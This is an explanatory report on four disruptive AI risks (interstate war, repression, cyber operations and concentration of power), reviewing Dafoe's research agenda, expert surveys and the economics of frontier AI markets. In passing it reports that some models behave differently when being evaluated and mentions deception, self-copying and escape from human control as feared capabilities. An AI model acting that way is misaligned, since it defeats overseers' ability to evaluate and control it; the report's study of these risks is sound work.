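# Disruptive AI and global governance: war, repression, cyber operations and shifts of power

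## What the four risks are and where the list comes from

The disruptive risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that could result from AI systems working as their users intend. Four recur in the literature: war between states, repression by governments, large-scale cyber operations, and the concentration of economic and political power in a few companies and states. Researchers usually treat the loss of human control over AI as a separate danger, though a race between rivals can make it worse.

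The following examples illustrate the four risks. In a military crisis, commanders may act on a recommendation that an AI system produces within seconds rather than wait for a slower analysis that would have caught a mistake. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes this shrinking time for human judgement and ranks AI in nuclear command systems as the gravest long-term case. A dictator who wants to crush a protest has always needed officers and soldiers willing to go along. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would let the dictator do without them. Fraudsters who use spear phishing, which means writing a personal email to each victim, must first research the victim. That work limits how many people they can attack, and AI can do much of it. A company whose AI service attracts the most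 customers can collect the most data, use it to improve the service and pull further ahead of its rivals.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Advanced AI* means anticipated systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, whose supply chain contains *chokepoints*, stages so concentrated that whoever controls one can deny others access. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so releasing one speeds up *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, including its adoption in practice.

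### Dafoe's list and the report on malicious use

Most of the list goes back to *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote for a field that barely existed. The abstract names seven risks. Three are economic: workers losing their jobs to machines, greater inequality, and a world market that turns into an oligopoly. The other four are "reinforced totalitarianism", shifts and volatility in the power of states, "strategic instability", and a race to build AI in which the competitors give up safety and other things they value.

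An oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate, and Dafoe worried that a few firms would capture most of the value from AI services worldwide. "Reinforced" totalitarianism suggests regimes that become harder to dislodge, but Dafoe also warns in the agenda that democracies could slide back. (The abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford that January, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), has the milder "reinforced authoritarianism".) A shift in national power moves it towards one state, while volatility makes the future balance hard to predict, which can frighten governments even if nobody ends up ahead. Neither is the same as concentration of power, though a large enough shift would produce it by giving one state what theorists call a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals.

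The risk of war falls under the phrase "strategic instability". Dafoe lists several conditions that AI could disturb, including the security of nuclear retaliation, the stability of crises and the *offence–defence balance*, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. He expected that such changes could tempt a great power into *preventive war*, which a state starts because it fears being weaker later, or let a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.

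Dafoe says in his preface that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for researchers, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize them, and that this doesn't necessarily mean he thought them probable. He also didn't tie these risks to superintelligence. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), he said that the AI of that year, with more data, sensors and computing capacity, could already produce extreme systemic risks. Most of the list is therefore relevant even to someone who doubts that machines will ever outthink people.

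Cyber operations are not among the seven, though the body of the agenda mentions them as a near-term security problem, and Dafoe put them under military advantage in slides for a machine-learning conference. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) did more to establish them as a separate risk in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They looked about five years ahead and sorted threats into digital security (hacking and fraud), physical security (drones and other machines) and political security (surveillance, persuasion and deception). They thought threats to political security were most serious in authoritarian states.

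The argument rests on two properties of software. An AI system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Attackers have long had to choose between a crude attack on many people and a careful attack on a few. A system with both properties makes this trade-off less severe. More actors can carry out careful attacks, repeat them more often, and aim them at targets that were previously not worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to a secret police force. Once built, a facial recognition system can monitor many more cameras than human analysts can, for far less than their wages.

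The list needs both works because Brundage and colleagues left out threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom on safety or a conflict that escalates out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They called these threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. Dafoe's phrases about national power and strategic instability cover them.

There is no settled view on which of the four risks matters most. In February 2026, a team at OpenAI published a paper on AI and international security that drew on interviews with former US defence secretaries and national security advisers. The team expects changes in the foundations of national power to have the largest effects, ahead of autonomous weapons or cyber operations (Laird, 2026, *AI and International Security*).

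### Misuse, accident and structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the gap between the two 2018 works a name, *structural risk*. The term refers to harm that comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. They added it to the two categories they saw analysts using. *Misuse* is harm from hostile or unethical use, such as a forged video that disrupts an election. *Accident* is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either a person's action or a system's failure.

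Nuclear deterrence is their clearest example. It depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose state A builds an AI system to analyze satellite and sensor data for early warning of an attack. The same system can also help A locate state B's missiles and submarines, which gives B reason to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. B can tolerate that doubt in ordinary times, but in a crisis, waiting may mean losing the ability to retaliate. B's leaders therefore come under pressure to escalate early, and A's leaders, who can foresee this, have reason to act quickly too.

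If war follows, no one has misused anything, and the system has worked as its engineers intended. A wanted warning and B wanted to survive. The fighting need not involve an AI weapon. Replacing one nervous general would not have helped much either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish a structural risk from the other two by whether the danger stays roughly the same when a single actor behaves better. They wrote that the plausibility of their example remained to be seen. Their historical parallel is also disputed. On one reading of 1914, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped to start a war that few of them wanted, but historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

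The three categories are more useful for asking what caused an event than for sorting events, because one event can belong to all of them. For example, commercial pressure contributed to a technical accident in early 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

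The four risks are also a mix of misuse and structural risks. Repression and cybercrime look like misuse, though a government would call surveillance of its dissidents policing. Market concentration is almost entirely structural, since customers do nothing wrong by choosing the better product. Cyber operations between states are partly structural, because if AI favours the attacker, each state has more reason to break into the other's networks before a crisis starts.

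### Two ideas from international relations

Within a country, the government can address structural problems through law. A legislature passes a safety law, an agency inspects firms, and a court fines those that cheat, so honest firms no longer lose business by being careful. States have no authority above them that can make and enforce law, a condition that scholars of international relations call *anarchy*. The term does not imply chaos. Dafoe's later chapter, also titled *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, describes the resulting security dilemma, in which each state's last resort is force, so each arms for its own safety and thereby makes the others feel less safe.

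Anarchy also makes agreements between states hard to enforce, because there is no court to hold the stronger party to the contract as there would be within a country. A bargain can therefore fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger, which theorists call a *commitment problem*.

The other idea is that a group can fail to get what all its members want when each of them gains by defecting. In the table, states A and B each choose between holding back on a risky military use of AI and racing ahead with it. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A's result comes first in each cell.

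| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would reverse the choice, but someone has to detect the racing and impose the penalty. Detection is the task of *verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

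Real governments do reason like this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risks but still thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. However, the table leaves out that states deal with each other repeatedly, can punish one another, and sometimes fear the shared danger more than they want the lead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases in which even rivals cooperated, at least for a while.

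### What frontier AI can do, and three outlooks on where it is going

How urgent these risks are depends on what the technology can do. In 2017 progress was still fairly easy to measure. Brundage and colleagues reported that in about five years the best image-recognition systems had gone from correctly labelling around 70% of the pictures in a standard test to 98%, while people scored 95%. They treated convincing chatbots as a future development. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), leading frontier systems could query and condense large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, generate realistic synthetic media and help users plan scientific or operational tasks with many steps. Their performance was uneven. A model might solve a hard programming problem and then fail at a closely related one, and a high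 score on a law-school admission test did not show that it could practise law. Some models also behave differently when they are being evaluated, and more capable ones can appear before a careful evaluation is complete, so any such description becomes outdated within months.

People draw opposite conclusions from this record. The Federation, a think tank founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists, sorts them into three camps. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the work. The Federation's companion volume, the *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), applies the three outlooks to cyber risk. For the other three risks, readers have to infer the implications from what each camp assumes.

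The first camp sees AI as a *mirage*, a limited technology that investors, vendors and officials have talked up, much as they did cryptocurrencies. It considers the fear of AI-driven cyberattacks overrated, and thinks a bubble should worry people more than an oligopoly of AI companies, since the companies may never turn a profit. War and repression remain risks even if this camp is right, because an army can deploy a system before it works and a government can jail people based on a bad classifier's output. The Federation itself grants that limited technology does real harm once enough institutions adopt it.

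The *normal technology* camp compares AI with steam and electricity, which had sweeping effects but took decades to do so because factories and offices had to reorganise around them. On this view, cyber risk looks manageable as defensive tools spread over the next couple of decades. Power would still shift towards the states that absorb AI fastest, but slowly enough for others to respond. In war, the main danger would be automation bias, the habit of trusting a system that works well enough to seem reliable but isn't. Repression would grow as fast as ministries and police forces learned to use the tools.

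The *autonomous power* camp thinks present systems may be early versions of something far more capable than people, perhaps arriving within years and possibly an actor in its own right. In this view, all four risks become acute together. Cyberattacks could run beyond human control, which this camp thinks calls for a revolutionary approach to regulation. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal, and a rival who believed that would have a motive for preventive war. The Federation lists loss of control and the concentration of power among this camp's main fears. A ruler or a company with such systems would depend far less on the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation has so far limited what those at the top can do.

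## What experts say when they are asked for numbers

The three camps disagree about how capable AI will become, and no experiment can settle that in advance. Researchers have therefore asked specialists how likely or how worrying they find the risks. These surveys show which dangers specialists take seriously and how much they disagree, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely the dangers are. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale in question, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past frequencies or check whether specialists can estimate it accurately.

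### A panel of 272 experts

The most detailed figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and read one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Repeating the questions should remove disagreements that come from misreading them, and anonymity should stop a senior person's opinion from swaying everyone else. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in AI research, risk or governance, or had made three substantial contributions to the field. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 panellists.

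The panel rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. For each risk, each panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Fifteen points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe within five years. Panellists did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

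An outcome counted as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across several countries, a total surveillance state, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The table shows the panel's average probabilities for the three risks closest to war, cyber operations and the concentration of power.

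| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Panellists with expertise in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the panel, so the intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. Individual opinions vary more widely than that, and the average itself could be far from the truth. Only "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, scored higher than these three risks. The panel gave them a 21.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, or 12% with mitigations. That category includes harm from people who misuse AI as well as from systems that escape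 human control.

The categories fit the four risks badly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" groups malware with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, and covers everything from a state's weapons programme to a lone person with an off-the-shelf tool. The 21% is therefore not the chance of a cyber catastrophe or of a war. "Power centralization" combines companies with governments and adds the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems. War between great powers has no category of its own, so a panellist who feared that AI would drive two nuclear states into a war neither wanted would have had to put that fear under weapons or competition.

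Repression has no category of its own either. The nearest is "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale", which combines malicious surveillance with propaganda and automated censorship. The panel's estimate of its chance of catastrophe with mitigations must be between 5% and 10%, since every risk on the list stayed at 5% or more and only five others stayed above 10%. Loss of privacy falls in the same range. Neither was among the panel's top five risks by average severity under business as usual.

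In the mitigation column, pragmatic efforts cut the probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, but the probability for power centralization by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues list several reasons why some risks might fall further than others. Panellists may think those risks are easier to reduce, or may know of measures already under way. A risk that starts higher also has more room to fall, but power centralization started higher and fell less. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and technical fixes alone would not change that.

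This contrast supports only cautious conclusions, because different groups of panellists rated the two risks. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid anchoring people on arbitrary details, so one panellist may have imagined a treaty with inspections and another a voluntary code of conduct.

### What a 21% chance of catastrophe means

The definition of catastrophe is broad, and the money threshold is probably the easiest part of it to meet. Malware that shut down ports, hospitals and payment systems in several countries could cost $100 billion and kill relatively few people. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people who tested the questionnaire pointed out that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion,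 and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion.

Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as the same level of harm values each death at $100,000, a price that few safety regulators would accept. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The answers don't show which threshold a panellist had in mind. The 18% for power centralization could reflect a fear of lasting dictatorship or of very large economic losses, so the data don't support reading it as the chance of dictatorship.

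Forecasting tournaments, where participants often debate before settling on a probability, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01–0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030. Even the top of that range is one-sixtieth of 21%. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, and events that deadly are much rarer than ones that cost $100 billion.

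The panel's figures may be high partly because of who answered. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. They have no record on AI catastrophes, so their lower numbers don't prove the specialists wrong. Still, the pattern is a reason to discount the panel's figures somewhat.

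Saeri and colleagues reply that their averages agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. By that standard, a panel at 20% and a platform at 2% would agree. The platform question they cite, about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion, also sets a much lower threshold for deaths than theirs and a higher one for money.

The panel selected itself in two ways. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours rating its dangers. Panellists also rated only the risks they said they knew about. This is sensible because an expert on malware may have nothing useful to say about market power, but people who spend years studying a danger usually do so because they think it is serious.

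All the panellists, whatever their expertise, could pick up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation, surveillance and influence with 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk at most 12.5%. Because these three risks stand out even when the whole panel votes, their place near the top is more believable than the exact probabilities. The vote is only a partial check, however, and about three-quarters of the panel left out each of these risks. The leading risks are also too close together for their order to mean much, because the five highest average severity ratings lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5.

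An average can hide disagreement. If four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a fifth puts it at 80%, the average is 20%, which none of them believes. The panel's averages may hide a similar split, because the panellists disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement over power centralization and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record to anchor an estimate, than over dangers that have one, such as cybercrime.

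The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. These probabilities can't be added together, because a single event could fall under several risks. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The numbers are still useful. Saeri and colleagues point out that many official frameworks for managing risk, including guidelines for dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Even a tenth of the panel's 21% would be about 2%, which is still uncomfortably high for a harm of that size. The case for taking precautions therefore doesn't depend on the panel being well calibrated. Choosing between precautions would require better evidence, since Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work or what they cost.

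### Foreign-policy experts on governance and the concentration of AI

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveys a different group and looks further ahead, to 2035. The respondents were members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and of a network of similar institutes abroad. The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, but only 237 people responded to every section. Most of the questions concern politics between states, which the Delphi panel's categories largely leave out.

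The respondents mostly agree about governance. More than 80% expect the rules for AI to have low coherence in 2035, meaning that the major countries won't follow common, enforceable rules. The median answer was 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also expect governments and markets to adopt competing technical standards for safety and security. Only 5% think that domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI. The respondents' leading domestic worries include democratic backsliding and AI companies capturing their regulators.

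The experts split over who will be able to build frontier AI. About 46% expect the ability to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10% of answers fell in the middle of the scale, between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether models will keep improving as they get larger, or may mean different things by "diffusion". Someone who counts everyone running a good open-weight model will see diffusion, while someone who counts only the builders of the best models will see an effective monopoly.

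Age explains part of the split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expect concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group makes up 41% of the people who gave their age. Without that group, about 57% expect concentration, so the slight overall majority for diffusion depends on how many people aged 65 or over answered. Brandt and Segal offer no reason for the age gap. The three groups are small, with 65, 64 and 95 people, but the 29-point difference between the youngest and oldest of them is too large to dismiss as noise.

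Brandt and Segal also describe their scales inconsistently. In their results, a low governance score means weak coherence, and a capability score above 50 means concentration. In their note on coding, both sliders run the other way, with "fully coherent" and "highly concentrated" at zero. They probably reversed the scores for the charts, since they mention in the note that they oriented the charts for readability. The other answers support the governance results as published, because people who expected coherent rules would be unlikely to also expect competing standards. No other answers help confirm the direction of the capability scale. Reversing it would change 46 to 54 into 54 to 46, which is still close to an even split, but it would also reverse the age pattern.

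The respondents agree more about companies. Nearly 70% think the frontier AI laboratories will gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors, though this doesn't mean they expect companies to overpower governments. More than half also expect the ability to build frontier models to spread, so a good number must think today's leading companies will keep their political weight even after they lose their technical lead. A little over half expect the economic gains to go to a few people in the most developed countries.

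On war, respondents think that putting AI into military systems makes conflict between great powers more likely, because autonomous systems could escape control, cyberattacks could become faster, and commanders could miscalculate when they have to decide quickly. Brandt and Segal give no percentage for this finding, so the size of the majority is unclear. Respondents also think that a conflict would worsen other risks. If the conflict were between the United States and China, 53% think that frontier AI would become more concentrated, and 53% that governance would become more fragmented. One explanation for the greater concentration is that both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely.

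When asked what could bring about a binding multilateral agreement, respondents most often named a deal between Washington and Beijing. But 43% think a binding treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. They may have been thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited the number of states with nuclear weapons and let the existing powers keep theirs. A similar AI treaty that lowered the risk of war could also entrench the companies and states already in the lead.

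Brandt and Segal acknowledge that the sample is not representative, and most of these opinions come from one side of the rivalry. Of the 232 people who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America each accounted for under 1%. Some 73% of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI. Their views therefore deserve more weight on whether states will agree on rules than on how many organisations will be able to train a frontier model in 2035.

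### Smaller panels and interviews

Experts can rank risks differently when asked how worried they are than when asked how likely a catastrophe is. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) asked experts from government, universities, companies and civil society to rate their concern from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 respondents gave a 5 to political misuse, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion, and nine of 15 gave a 5 to cyberattacks. Only one of 14 gave a 5 to physical attacks, though nine more gave a 4.

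The SIPRI group was most worried about the area that includes surveillance, while Saeri and colleagues' panel rated weapons and cyberattacks as more likely to end in catastrophe. Fifteen people are too few to establish a real difference, but a plausible explanation is that surveillance and propaganda can do serious harm every day without passing a threshold such as a million deaths. A person can be very worried about them and still give them a modest chance of catastrophe. The Delphi panel's answers fit this explanation, since disinformation and surveillance missed its top five for severity but came third when panellists picked their greatest worries. Both the SIPRI question and the Delphi category combined surveillance with deception and persuasion, so neither result measures fear of repression alone.

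The SIPRI group also judged whether generative AI creates new threats or mainly extends old ones. Nine of 14 called it game-changing in the digital domain, and eight of 15 did in the political domain. Three of 11 called it game-changing for physical attacks, and the rest were split between thinking it mainly enlarged existing threats and thinking it changed their character.

Boulanin and colleagues noticed in the discussions that an expert's answer depends on what the expert knows best. AI specialists tend to stress what a new model can do, while specialists in a particular threat tend to compare it with earlier technologies and find the change smaller. On biological weapons, for example, many AI researchers fear that models will give dangerous knowledge to people who lack it. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs money, practical skill and the intention to kill, and that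 the work proved hard and expensive in past weapons programmes. Both groups may be right about the part they know. A survey's result therefore depends partly on how many experts of each kind the organisers invited.

Geography and money influence the answers too. According to Boulanin and colleagues, experts who come from poorer countries or study them often put present harms first, such as inequality and environmental damage, while fears of losing control of AI come mostly from experts and organisations in richer countries. Philanthropists have also spent heavily on research into extreme risks, by some accounts $110–130 million in 2024. Critics complain that this draws researchers away from harms that AI already causes. The funding affects how many people make a career of studying extreme risks, and so how many can be surveyed about them, but it isn't evidence that the risks are imaginary.

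For its February 2026 paper on international security, the OpenAI team interviewed people instead of collecting ratings. The 18 people the team thanks for speaking with them include leaders of American nuclear weapons laboratories and former officials. The interviewees warned that AI could leave governments less time to decide in a crisis and could make it politically easier to go to war, since a leader who risks fewer soldiers has less to explain to voters. They also feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to watch their citizens, suppress dissent and manipulate whole populations into supporting a war.

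In these interviews, people who have run armies and intelligence agencies explained why they worry about AI, which a percentage can't show. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, thought that the military effect of AI would depend less on the technology than on whether armed forces could absorb it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action.

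OpenAI has an interest in the subject, because a company that sells frontier AI benefits if governments see it as a foundation of national power and its makers as partners they can't do without. One of the team's conclusions is that policymakers need more technical information from AI companies. That may well be true, but readers should weigh it with OpenAI's interest in mind. One of the interviewees was OpenAI's chief economist. Another, Neil Thompson of MIT, belongs to the core team behind the Delphi study, so the two works are not fully independent. The team also doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, and all 18 built their careers at American institutions.

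### An earlier survey of researchers and voters

An earlier survey measured likelihood and severity separately, whereas the Delphi panel's scale combines them. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters to rate 18 scenarios on both. Both groups thought that extreme outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic disruption or loss of privacy, but much worse if they happened. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the two groups differed more on damage than on likelihood. The voters also wanted AI to develop more slowly.

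Researchers who thought that great-power conflict or authoritarianism would do great damage also tended to give high damage scores to catastrophic scenarios such as civilisational collapse. However, they treated the likelihoods of many of these risks as fairly separate. Voters linked the probabilities more often, for example connecting misuse to geopolitical dangers, and geopolitical dangers to catastrophe. If one risk can cause another, as the CFR respondents thought a war between the United States and China would, the voters' approach may be better. But the links may also appear just because people who are anxious about AI give high numbers to everything.

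Recruitment was even harder than for the Delphi study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed about 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes' work. Only 120 (1.5%) took part, and the views of the rest are unknown. Most of these participants build AI systems, whereas the Delphi panelists study AI's dangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers were not worried enough, perhaps because their own work might cause the harm, or the voters were too worried because of vivid scenarios such as terrorism.

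### Where experts agree and where they split

Agreement is broadest on governance. In the 2024 survey, majorities of both researchers and voters wanted international bodies and treaties to manage the risks of advanced AI, and few wanted to leave this to technology companies. Two years later, more than four in five CFR respondents expected no coherent set of rules by 2035. These results suggest that many specialists want international control but doubt that it will come, because rivals find it hard to agree on rules and check that others follow them. The Delphi panel estimated a roughly 14% chance that governance failure would lead to catastrophe by 2030.

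Experts also largely agree that people will misuse AI, and disagree mostly about how much damage this will do. For structural risks, Boulanin and colleagues found disagreement about both the damage and the likelihood. This is to be expected, because structural risks depend on longer chains of causes. An expert can predict more fraud just by extending what criminals already do, but predicting a war that starts because one state fears another's lead in AI requires guessing how fast the technology will improve, whether armies can use it, what the rival will believe about it and how a frightened government will act. Small disagreements about each step add up to a large disagreement about the risk of war.

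Agreement about which risks belong on the list is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists draw on earlier ones. Boulanin and colleagues took their questions from the framework that Brundage and colleagues published in 2018. The Delphi panel's categories came from the MIT catalogue, which is a digest of earlier lists. When experts rank the items on an inherited list, their rankings can't show what the list leaves out. The Delphi panel's list, for example, had no category for war.

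A survey of beliefs is most useful when it reveals a disagreement that other evidence could settle. One such disagreement is whether a few organisations will continue to control frontier AI, because researchers can track how much it costs to train a model and how many organisations can afford it. The probabilities of catastrophe are much harder to test. If AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause no catastrophe by September 2030, that will not refute the panel's 21% estimate, which left a 79% chance of that outcome.

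## Why a few companies lead in frontier AI

The foreign-policy experts surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations split almost evenly over whether two or three actors or dozens will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. There is an economic reason to expect the smaller number. A frontier model costs a great deal to create and very little to use, and products with such costs, such as operating systems, often end up with a handful of sellers. So far, though, the companies that make AI models compete much harder with one another than the companies that supply their chips do.

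### Why size lowers costs

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of a large AI model into three parts. Training a general model on huge amounts of data is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people use the model. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine adds a smaller fixed cost. Each answer then uses a little computing power, which is a variable cost.

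Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model costs $10 billion and supplying each unit of use costs $1. A company that sells 10 billion units has to recover $1 of training cost on each, so its average cost is $2. A company that sells 2.5 billion units has to recover $4 on each, so its average cost is $5. At a price of $3, the larger company makes a profit of $10 billion and the smaller one loses $5 billion, even if their models are equally good. The larger company can then pay for its next model out of profit, while the smaller one has to persuade investors to fund both its losses and its next model.

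Economists call this an economy of scale. AI also has economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, edit a letter and plan a holiday. A company that owns a good model can enter a new line of business for the cost of adapting the model.

The number of companies that can survive depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with the market. If customers buy 10 billion units, four equal companies sell 2.5 billion each at an average cost of $5 per unit. If the market grows to 40 billion units, each sells 10 billion and the average cost falls to $2. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over about 15 years. If the market grew more slowly than this spending, it would support fewer and fewer companies. But better models also attract more customers, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or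 expected profits will grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but this is very uncertain. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. At the growth rate they cite (3.09 times a year), that would reach about $350 billion in 2030, roughly a third of their figure. They also note that the trend must eventually slow, because no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever.

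### Scarce inputs and feedback

A newcomer with enough money still needs chips, electricity, data and people, and some of these, such as electricity, take years to obtain. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. A company whose sites already have power therefore has an advantage that a richer competitor can't quickly buy.

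Skilled researchers tend to go where the compute is, since they need it to work on the best models. New companies often have to hire them away from the leaders at a premium. Universities, which train the next generation, find it hard to compete. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Large technology companies also own emails, videos and social media posts that they can use for training, while much of the open web is closing to data collection. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking probably hurts newcomers most, because older companies may have collected the material before the sites blocked it. Developers can replace some of the missing data with AI-generated text, but this takes compute, which is also scarce.

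A company's users can help it improve its product by generating more training data. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters for AI models as it does for digital platforms, although user data is not the main source of improvement in the models. Unlike members of a social network, ChatGPT users gain little directly when others join. The feedback from data doesn't guarantee dominance either. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging firms can benefit if each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) varied the strength of the feedback in a simulated market to find the point where an oligopoly becomes a monopoly. The simulation doesn't measure how strong the feedback is in reality. Habit can also give a company an advantage, since many customers stay with the service they already know.

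The most important feedback may come from using AI to build AI. By late 2024, AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. A laboratory with a better internal model can develop the next one faster, then use that model to speed up work on its successor. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could keep widening the leader's advantage, but only if progress doesn't become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, better tools may only keep progress at the same pace.

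### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), for which they add up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example.

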